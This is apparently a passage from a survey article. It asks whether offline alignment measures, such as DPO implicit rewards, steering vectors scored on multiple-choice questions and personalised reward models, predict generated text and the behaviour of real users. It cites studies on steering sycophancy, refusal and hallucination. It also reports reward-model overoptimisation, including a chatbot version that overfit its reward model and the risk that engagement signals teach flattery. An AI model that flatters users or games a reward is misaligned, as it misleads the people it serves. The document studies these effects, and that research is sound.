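This is far worse than guessing, and it happens because a language model's probabilities for all possible next tokens sum to one. If training makes "Absolutely" more likely as the first word of an answer, it takes probability from other words that could have come first, such as "Certainly". A paraphrase of a preferred response can therefore lose probability because it would have fitted equally well. Razin and colleagues also prove that an implicit scorer never does better than chance on words absent from its training pairs, provided that responses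 are one word long and the model's internal representations stay fixed.

The effect was weaker with realistic data. Across six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, trained on a general chat dataset, the implicit scorers usually did worse than the explicit ones on paraphrased or translated responses, but they did as well or better on mathematics and code.

The same study has the clearest example of a model that can rank responses but not write correct ones. The task was to find a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. Such a route is easy to check but hard to find. A small Pythia model, used as an implicit scorer, ranked 99.3% of new pairs correctly but produced no correct routes, even for networks in its training data. The theory allows this because an implicit scorer can rank every correct response above every incorrect one by a margin δ even if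 the total probability of correct responses has grown by no more than a factor of e^(δ/β). With δ = β, a model that started with a one-in-a-billion chance of a correct answer might end with less than three in a billion.

A tuned model's accuracy on stored pairs depends on both what it has learned about quality and how closely the wording matches its training data. Policy accuracy in personalised alignment is also calculated from summed token log-probabilities, so wording may affect it in the same way.

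### Steering on multiple choice and in open text

Activation steering changes a model's behaviour without retraining it. The most common version starts with pairs of texts that do and don't show some behaviour, such as sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with whatever the user believes. The researcher records the model's internal activations h at one layer for each text and averages the differences:

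$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(h_i^{+} - h_i^{-}\big)$$

While the model runs, the researcher adds αv to the activations at that layer. A positive α should strengthen the behaviour and a negative one should weaken it.

Much of the evidence that steering works comes from questions with two lettered answers. The score is the model's probability of the letter that matches the target behavior, divided by the combined probability of the two letters. This again measures the model's policy only over stored options.

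Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, tested several ways of computing the vector on a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model, using both multiple-choice questions and free-form answers scored by GPT-4. The average difference did best on most tasks. For example, on multiple-choice questions about refusing requests, it reached 90% accuracy, compared with 80% for a vector from a classifier and 64% for one from principal component analysis. Multiple-choice tests thus seem to be a reasonable guide to which method is best, but the best method in both formats could still have a much smaller effect, or none, on some behaviours in free text.

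*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) tested fixed interventions in both formats, using four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Raj chose each layer and steering strength on multiple-choice questions, allowing a loss of up to 3 percentage points on three standard benchmarks, and then made no further changes. The effects were almost the same on new multiple-choice questions. Across the interventions selected at all the loss limits in the study, the average shift in probability was 0.125 on the questions used for selection and 0.124 on new ones.

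Raj then had the models write answers to 24 open-ended prompts for each of three behaviours. GPT-5.6 Sol scored each answer from 0 to 4 for how strongly it showed the behaviour, with the source model and setting hidden.

| Behaviour | Negative steering | No steering | Positive steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | about 2.08 | 1.86 | about 2.08 |

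Raj's steering changed sycophancy as intended in both directions. Negative steering weakened refusals, but positive steering didn't strengthen them. Hallucination, which means inventing facts or accepting a false premise, rose slightly with steering in either direction.

When Raj applied the same vectors to two-option questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, they shifted answers as intended in seven of the eight combinations of model and direction. The vectors therefore worked on new content in the old format, so unfamiliar questions don't explain the hallucination result in the new format. One possible reason for that result is that steering in either direction disrupts the model somewhat, which leads it to make more things up. Under the same interventions, accuracy fell by an average of 10 percentage points on GSM8K, where models write out solutions, whereas all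 three benchmarks that Raj had protected involve choosing among fixed options. Most of the individual declines on GSM8K were within the margin of error, though, because the test had only 64 questions.

Llama 3.1 also sometimes failed to stop writing when steered. When an answer hit the length limit, Raj reran it with a limit of 4,096 tokens, and Llama 3.1 still didn't finish on 7 of 24 prompts under negative refusal steering and 5 of 24 under positive hallucination steering. The other models had no such failures. A test that reads the probability of one letter can't detect this problem. Raj dropped these prompts for Llama 3.1 before scoring, so the averages in the table leave out the worst failures and probably make steering look slightly better than it was. Nobody checked the judge's scores against human ratings.

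### Choosing where to steer

Steering works only at some layers, and finding them normally means testing many combinations of layer and strength. Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, used a shortcut based on how well the training examples separate. They project the activations onto the steering direction and compute

$$d' = \frac{|m_+ - m_-|}{\sqrt{(s_+^2 + s_-^2)/2}}$$

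where m and s² are the mean and variance of the projections for examples with (+) and without (−) the behaviour. A layer with a high d′ separates the two groups clearly.

The experiments covered five behaviours on three models. On multiple-choice questions, steering at the layer with the highest d′ gave a median of 83% of the best possible improvement. Trying the top three layers gave 97%, with 15 test runs instead of 110.

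The rule for choosing a layer also worked for open-ended text when Hundia and colleagues averaged the activations over all the tokens of a response. The top-ranked layer then achieved a median of 89% of the best improvement, and the top three achieved 100%. When they used only the last token, the top-ranked layer achieved 33%. Because they had rebuilt the vectors and recomputed d′ from open-ended responses, these results don't establish that a layer chosen on multiple-choice questions would also work for open-ended text.

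For three of the five behaviours, the position of a multiple-choice answer's activations along the steering direction indicated almost perfectly whether steering had worked on that question. In open-ended text, however, the relationship varied widely between behaviours, models and ways of building the vector.

### What separates the results that carry over

The clearest pattern is that results carry over better when the method is built from text similar to what the model will write. Offline training improved when some of the responses came from the starting model, and layer selection worked in open text with vectors built from open text.

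Both 2026 steering studies used Llama 3.1 8B, so their results can be roughly compared. Hundia and colleagues raised the model's hallucination score in open text from 0.26 to 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 1. Raj's vector for the same behaviour, built from two-option questions, left the model unable to finish about a fifth of its answers. But Hundia and colleagues also chose the steering strength by scoring open-ended answers, discarded settings that produced garbled text, and set no limit on lost capabilities. Any of these choices could explain the difference. To isolate the cause, a researcher would have to build both vectors for one model and choose their strengths the same way.

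Distance from the original model probably matters as well. Ranking accuracy and win rate diverged only after DPO had moved the weights far from their starting values. In Raj's experiments, stronger steering correlated with worse prediction of ordinary text (rank correlation 0.82). These studies measure distance in different units, so their results can't be combined into a general limit.

It is harder to tell which behaviours will carry over from multiple choice to open text. Sycophancy may carry over easily because agreeing or disagreeing is a single decision, often made in the opening words, much like choosing a letter, whereas an invented fact can appear anywhere in an answer. This is only a guess from three behaviours and 24 prompts each, and the obvious statistical predictor, how clearly a behaviour's examples separate, would have suggested the opposite. Hallucination examples separated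 much more clearly than sycophancy examples in Hundia and colleagues' multiple-choice data, yet sycophancy was the behaviour that Raj could steer in both directions in open text.

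## Tests against what people wrote, chose and used

Most of the results so far come from evaluators that are models or programs. A few studies instead compare offline scores with what people did, such as the titles they gave their papers, the answers they voted for, the emails they opened and the chatbots they kept using.

### Ranking a user's preferences and steering towards them

Rezk and colleagues compared reward models that learn one person's preferences from at most a hundred labelled pairs, and in some cases from a few dozen or fewer. They used these for reward-guided decoding, because training a separate language model for every user would cost too much. For comparison, they included "global" reward models, which pool everyone's labels.

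They first asked whether ranking accuracy predicts policy accuracy, the share of labelled pairs in which the whole decoding score is higher for the preferred response. On TLDR, a set of Reddit summaries with simple style preferences, it mostly didn't:

| Reward model | Ranking accuracy | Policy accuracy, 135M model | Policy accuracy, 1.7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRE | 82.6% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
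| MPU-Avg | 77.8% | 52.9% | 52.9% |
| MPU | 76.8% | 50.0% | 55.1% |
| Global RM | 73.7% | 58.8% | 60.3% |
| VPL | 68.7% | 59.8% | 60.7% |
| PReF | 65.3% | 46.7% | 49.7% |
| GenARM (global) | 53.7% | 53.1% | 62.6% |
| Global RM-v2 | 38.7% | 53.1% | 62.5% |
| No reward model | – | 62.0% | 64.6% |

The Kendall correlation between the two accuracies was 0.31 for the smallest language model and 0.08 and 0.09 for the larger two. LoRE, which learns a few shared reward functions and gives each user their own mix of them, is the clear exception, because its ranking accuracy carried over almost completely. Without LoRE, the averages in the table give a correlation of −0.52 for the 1.7B model. But with only eight methods, a Kendall correlation has to reach about 0.6 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

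The comparison with the unguided model is also flawed, because Rezk and colleagues averaged that model's log-probability over tokens but summed the guided scores. Summing tends to penalise long responses, so some of the guided results below 62% may reflect length rather than bad guidance.

On PRISM, the dataset of feedback from 75 countries, the correlations were 0.17 to 0.29. The global reward model ranked the most pairs correctly, 77.9%, but its policy accuracy was about the same as that of VPL, which ranked 68.4% correctly. This test used one pair for each of 139 users, so each accuracy has a margin of error of about 7 or 8 points. On the full test set, the global model's ranking accuracy was 64.5%.

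### Titles that researchers wrote

To test generated text as well, Rezk and colleagues built Pref-LaMP from the abstracts and titles of researchers' papers. The preferred response is the title the author gave the paper, and the rejected one is the real title of a similar paper. They first used titles written by a language model as the rejected responses, but a simple classifier could identify these without learning anything about the author.

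Since every abstract comes with its author's title, the guided model can write a title of its own for comparison. The main measure, ROUGE-1, is in its usual form twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in both titles, here multiplied by 100. The self-judged win rate is how often a reward model scores its own guided title above the unguided model's title. These are the results with a 7-billion-parameter language model:

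| Method | Ranking accuracy | Policy accuracy | Self-judged win rate | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | – | – | – | 45.46 |
| Global RM | 85.0% | 69.1% | 99.9% | 45.96 |
| LoRE | 65.6% | 71.0% | 73.7% | 45.97 |
| MPU-Avg | 67.3% | 64.0% | 69.9% | 45.92 |
| GenARM | 83.9% | 72.1% | 99.8% | 45.17 |
| LoRE-Alt | 85.0% | 66.5% | 96.3% | 41.07 |
| Global RM-v2 | 84.7% | 78.4% | 84.4% | 38.91 |
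| VPL | 43.6% | 67.8% | 48.4% | 37.57 |

The global reward model scored its own titles higher 99.9% of the time, but those titles were only half a point closer to the authors' titles. GenARM's titles were slightly further away. The Kendall correlations of ROUGE-1 with ranking accuracy, policy accuracy and win rate were between −0.02 and −0.19 across four sizes of language model. Rezk and colleagues conclude that no existing metric predicts whether a personalised method will generate text that fits the user.

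### Did the rewards change the text?

The reward models Global RM, LoRE and MPU-Avg differ by almost 20 points in ranking accuracy, yet their ROUGE-1 scores are within 0.05 points of each other at all four model sizes. Scores this close would be very unlikely if the three had steered the language model towards different titles. More likely they led to nearly the same titles, which would happen if the guidance weight λ was too small for the rewards to change many tokens. Rezk and colleagues tuned λ for each reward model, partly on ROUGE-1 itself, so the tuning would favour a small λ whenever guidance lowered that score.

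But the guided titles must differ from the unguided ones, because Global RM scored 99.9% of them higher. The decoding procedure may have changed the text in the same way for all three reward models, and Global RM may happen to score that change highly. This would explain both results, and a run with λ set to zero would test it. If this explanation is right, the near-identical ROUGE scores are not evidence that the three reward models contain equally little information about the users.

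Where the rewards clearly changed the text, the titles became less like the ones the authors wrote. VPL's score had a standard deviation of 14 points across training runs, so some runs must have gone badly wrong. Global RM and Global RM-v2 ranked pairs equally well, but their ROUGE-1 scores differed by seven points. This supports the narrower conclusion that ranking accuracy is a poor basis for choosing a reward model for guided decoding. The broader conclusion relies on evidence from one way of using a reward model and one kind of text.

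Word overlap is also a crude measure of whether a title suits its author. If the real title is "A Fast Method for Sorting Large Graphs", then "Sorting Large Graphs Quickly" has the right meaning but scores 55, while "A Slow Method for Sorting Large Graphs" scores 86. Rezk and colleagues also used BERTScore, which compares meanings, and the three near-identical methods tied on that too.

Some kinds of personalisation do raise the score. When the 7B model's prompt included examples of the user's preferences, chosen for their similarity to the new abstract, ROUGE-1 rose to 48.90, higher than with any reward model. With the 0.5B model, the same approach scored slightly below no guidance. Part of the gain may come from vocabulary. A researcher's related papers often share technical terms, and copying those terms raises the overlap without capturing the researcher's style.

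### Selecting finished texts instead

Reward-guided decoding needs scores for unfinished text, and much of the information may be lost in scoring it. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (Ma, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) tested best-of-n, which scores only finished text, on nine datasets of text by real users, including paper titles, news headlines and tweets. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote 64 candidates for each prompt. Choosing the candidate with the highest ROUGE-L, a measure based on the longest sequence of words shared in order, gave better scores as the number of candidates grew, up to 64. Choosing with the best of four general reward models achieved at most 23% of that gain, and less than 12% on eight of the nine datasets.

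The 23% figure understates what general reward models can do. Some of the gain from picking by the metric itself is luck, because one of the 64 candidates will happen to share more words with the reference, which no selector could predict. The reward models also saw the user's history in the prompt. *Personalized RewardBench* found that this lowers such models' accuracy, and it got better results by first turning the history into a list of the user's likely criteria.

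A selector trained for the task is a fairer comparison. Ma and colleagues trained a small network, with about 3 million parameters, to predict ROUGE-L from the language model's internal activations. It beat all four general reward models on every dataset. It also beat them on BLEU, another overlap measure, although ROUGE-L and BLEU agree on the best candidate in only 12% to 37% of pools. On recommendation texts, it did about as well as personalised reward models fitted to labelled comparisons, such as LoRE, PReF and VPL.

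Ma and colleagues then used the same network to guide decoding. Guided decoding usually did only as well as choosing among one to four candidates, and on news headlines it did worse than a single unguided sample. The network was much more useful for choosing finished texts than for steering unfinished ones, which suggests that some of the failures on Pref-LaMP come from guided decoding and not from the reward models. However, they did not ask any users whether the selected texts sounded more like the users' own writing.

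### Votes on nine trained models

Frick and colleagues trained nine language models, each with a different reward model. They sampled 16 responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to each of 8,000 prompts, and each reward model scored the responses. They then trained each language model with DPO on pairs made from its reward model's scores, with the top-scoring response as the preferred one and a lower-scoring response as the rejected one. The nine models and three untuned Llama models were on Chatbot Arena for six days in September 2024, where visitors cast 12,190 votes.

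The table gives each model's Arena score, a rating fitted to the votes, next to the reward model's accuracy on pairs with one correct and one incorrect answer.

| Reward model used for training | Accuracy on correctness pairs | Arena score |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 69% | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 62% | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B | 60% | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-8B | 64% | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-8B | 61% | 1189 |
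| None (the original model) | – | 1178 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 61% | 1176 |
| Skywork-Gemma-27B | 56% | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B | 63% | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B | 61% | 1172 |

The best and worst of the nine are 44 points apart, so voters would choose the best over the worst about 56% of the time. Four reward models produced no improvement that voters could detect, and the largest reward model, with 340 billion parameters, came last.

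Ranking accuracy on human votes predicted the Arena scores best, with a Pearson correlation of 0.77. When Frick and colleagues looked at each reward model's weaker prompt categories instead of its average, the correlation rose to 0.80. They suggest that training can exploit any domain where a reward model is weak. Accuracy on correctness pairs predicted the Arena scores less well, and scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with them.

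Frick and colleagues also had each reward model rank 20 language models from best to worst. How closely this ranking matched the human one had a near-zero correlation with the Arena scores. This makes sense, because the reward models were used in training to tell apart 16 answers from one model.

With nine models, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.22 to 0.95. It is also probably too high, because it was the best result among many metrics and categories. Removing a single model, Athene-RM-70B, lowers the correlation between the figures for correctness pairs and the Arena scores in the table from 0.60 to 0.33.

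The test also resembled the outcome unusually closely, because Chatbot Arena supplied the labelled pairs, most of the training prompts and the final votes. The final votes and the text were new, so the result isn't circular. But a developer whose users differ from Chatbot Arena's visitors should expect a weaker relationship between test and outcome.

### Emails refined with a scorer

Advertisers can check their predictions against behaviour much more easily than most developers can. *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (Lee, Samson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system used at Meta. A language model writes five variants of an advertising text, a scorer trained on past experiments ranks them, and the language model uses the ranking to write five more. The process can repeat.

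To check whether this improves the text or only the score, they trained two scorers on separate sets of past experiments. They used one to guide the writing and the other only to evaluate it.

| Gain according to | One round | Two rounds | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guiding scorer | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Held-out scorer | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.16 |

These are Bradley-Terry scores relative to the first batch of variants. On the held-out scorer, the win rate over that batch is about 59% after one round and 54% after three. The second round slightly raised the score on the guiding scorer but removed more than a third of the held-out gain, so Lee and colleagues used one round in practice. The held-out scores may still be too high, because the held-out scorer shares the guiding scorer's design.

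In the main field test, 50 versions of a promotional email went to 5.1 million people. Human copywriters wrote ten of them, and the system produced the other 40. Six of the system's versions had higher open rates than the best human version, and the top one's rate was 45.1% higher. In two smaller tests, the best machine-refined message beat the best human one by 46.7% and 36.2%.

The scorer ranked the final 50 emails poorly. The email it ranked first finished 43rd, and the winner was 19th on its list. None of the six best emails were in its top ten, though five were in its top 30. Lee and colleagues conclude that a scorer like this should be used to help build a list of candidates for live testing, not to pick the winner. This is sensible, but the ranking is weak evidence that the scorer can even help build the list, since 30 emails picked at random would include at least five of the best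 six about 22% of the time.

The scorer had already chosen most of the emails on the list, which removed many of the differences it can detect, so there is reason to expect it to rank them poorly. It could still be usefully accurate on the original drafts, even if its accuracy among the finalists is low.

Other factors could also explain the size of the improvement. Forty attempts are more likely than ten to produce an outstanding email, whoever writes them. If machine and human emails were equally good on average and equally varied, the top six would all come from the system 24% of the time. The test also had no emails that a language model wrote without the scorer's help, so it can't separate the benefit of the refinement from the benefit of using a language model at all.

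### Reward-model win rates and live users

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes repeated rounds of optimisation of Meta's social chatbot, which plays characters created by users of Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Between July 2024 and April 2025, Meta released eight new versions and compared each with the previous one in a seven-day randomised test.

The test measured engagement breadth and depth. Breadth is the average share of periods, such as days, in which a user engages with the chatbot. Depth is the average amount of engagement among users who engaged at all. Depth can rise because less interested people leave, so an increase is more informative when breadth also rises.

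Before each release, the team had reward models compare new responses from the old and new versions. Successful versions usually won 50% to 65% of these comparisons. Version 12 won 70.7% on prompts from users, the highest figure of any release, but it was the only one of the eight releases that failed. Breadth barely changed (+0.05%) and depth fell by 2.9%, whereas version 11 had raised breadth by 4.5% and depth by 18.2%.

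Version 12 had already shown a warning sign, winning only 43.7% of comparisons on prompts from internal testers. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had overfitted the reward model. They now aim for win rates of about 60% and treat anything above 65% as suspicious. The reasoning is plausible, but the threshold comes from a single failure in one product. The right threshold also depends on how different the two versions are, so 65% can't serve as a general limit.

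These win rates involve newly written text. Nie and colleagues also give results on stored pairs, and these show how quickly such a test set can go out of date. They trained four reward models, each with more recent labels than the last, and tested them on conversations from different months:

| Labels up to | Accuracy on September 2024 pairs | Accuracy on December 2024 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 72.5% | 57.5% |
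| October 2024 | 71.5% | 55.5% |
| November 2024 | 73.2% | 61.9% |
| December 2024 | 74.2% | 74.2% |

Four reward models looked almost equally good on the September pairs, but three of them were not far above chance on the December pairs. A team that kept using the September pairs would have missed this difference. Fresh data also helped in live use, where training on prompts from conversations with the latest version raised engagement depth by 10.6% and breadth by 1.6% over training on prompts from older versions.

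The labels can also hide progress because judging which reply is more engaging is subjective and one annotator's choice is noisy. Training a reward model on pairs that three annotators agreed about did not change its accuracy of 59.0% on test pairs with a single random label, but it raised accuracy from 66.8% to 70.9% on test pairs where all three agreed.

The live gains cannot be attributed to the reward models alone, because successive versions also had new training data and new features. Adding images to conversations raised breadth by about 2% in each of two releases.

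### Estimating policies from a health coach's logs

In *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (Ozolcer and Bae, 2025), seven students used an AI health coach that could search the web, run code on their fitness data and send emails, and they rated 280 of its replies. Ozolcer and Bae then estimated, without running a new test, how other policies would have done, such as always using a tool or never using one.

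The policies in this study choose only which tool to use, if any, and whether to be concise or detailed. This avoids multiplying hundreds of token ratios, which makes importance weights fail for long text. Weights exceeded the limit of 50 in at most 0.29% of turns. But the results apply only to those choices, and the study assumes that the language model would keep writing in the same way.

Always using a tool had the highest combined score, 0.304 (95% interval 0.001 to 0.524), compared with 0.044 (−0.045 to 0.198) for never using one, but the intervals overlap. More worryingly, always using a tool scored lower on both components reported separately, user satisfaction and an objective measure of tool success and engagement. Its lead therefore depends on how the combined score weights the components for different users. In the raw ratings, replies that used a tool averaged 4.02 stars and other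 replies averaged 4.38.

The averages also hid differences between people. For users with low health literacy but high confidence in their own abilities, always using a tool lowered estimated satisfaction by 1.4 standard deviations. Ozolcer and Bae rightly recommend reporting results by group, but with seven people in four groups, at least one group has only one member. The researchers also had to reconstruct the original system's probabilities of choosing each action, because nobody had recorded them. The study shows how to make such an estimate, but it included no live test of the favoured policy and so offers no evidence that the estimate is right.

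### What the human outcomes measure

Ranking accuracy had no useful relation to the outcome in Rezk and colleagues' study but was the best predictor in Frick and colleagues' study. The samples are too small to establish a contradiction, because each study has generation results for only nine reward models, and a modest positive relationship would be compatible with both. There are also good reasons to expect a real difference. For DPO, Frick and colleagues used the reward models to compare finished answers from the model being trained, which is close to what ranking accuracy measures. Rezk and colleagues used them on fragments of answers during guided decoding.

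The tests also measure different outcomes. Similarity to an author's title measures imitation, and the author might prefer a different title. An Arena vote is a stranger's immediate choice between two answers, usually made without checking facts, so it favors answers that make a good first impression. People decide whether to open an email before reading most of it, and Lee and colleagues don't report whether the recipients then bought anything.

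Engagement is the outcome furthest from what most alignment methods aim for. People may return to a chatbot because it is useful or because it flatters them. Nie and colleagues found that users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot was thanking them or wishing them good night. A reward model trained on those signals could learn to favor flattery, so the researchers used them only to help choose training examples and kept them out of reinforcement learning.

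The studies agree much more on what happens when a method optimises hard for one scorer. Global RM scored its own titles higher almost every time, with hardly any gain in similarity. The second round of email refinement improved only the score that guided it, and version 12 of the chatbot had the highest reward-model win rate but the worst live result. In the last two cases, a second score that wasn't being optimised showed the problem before any user was involved.
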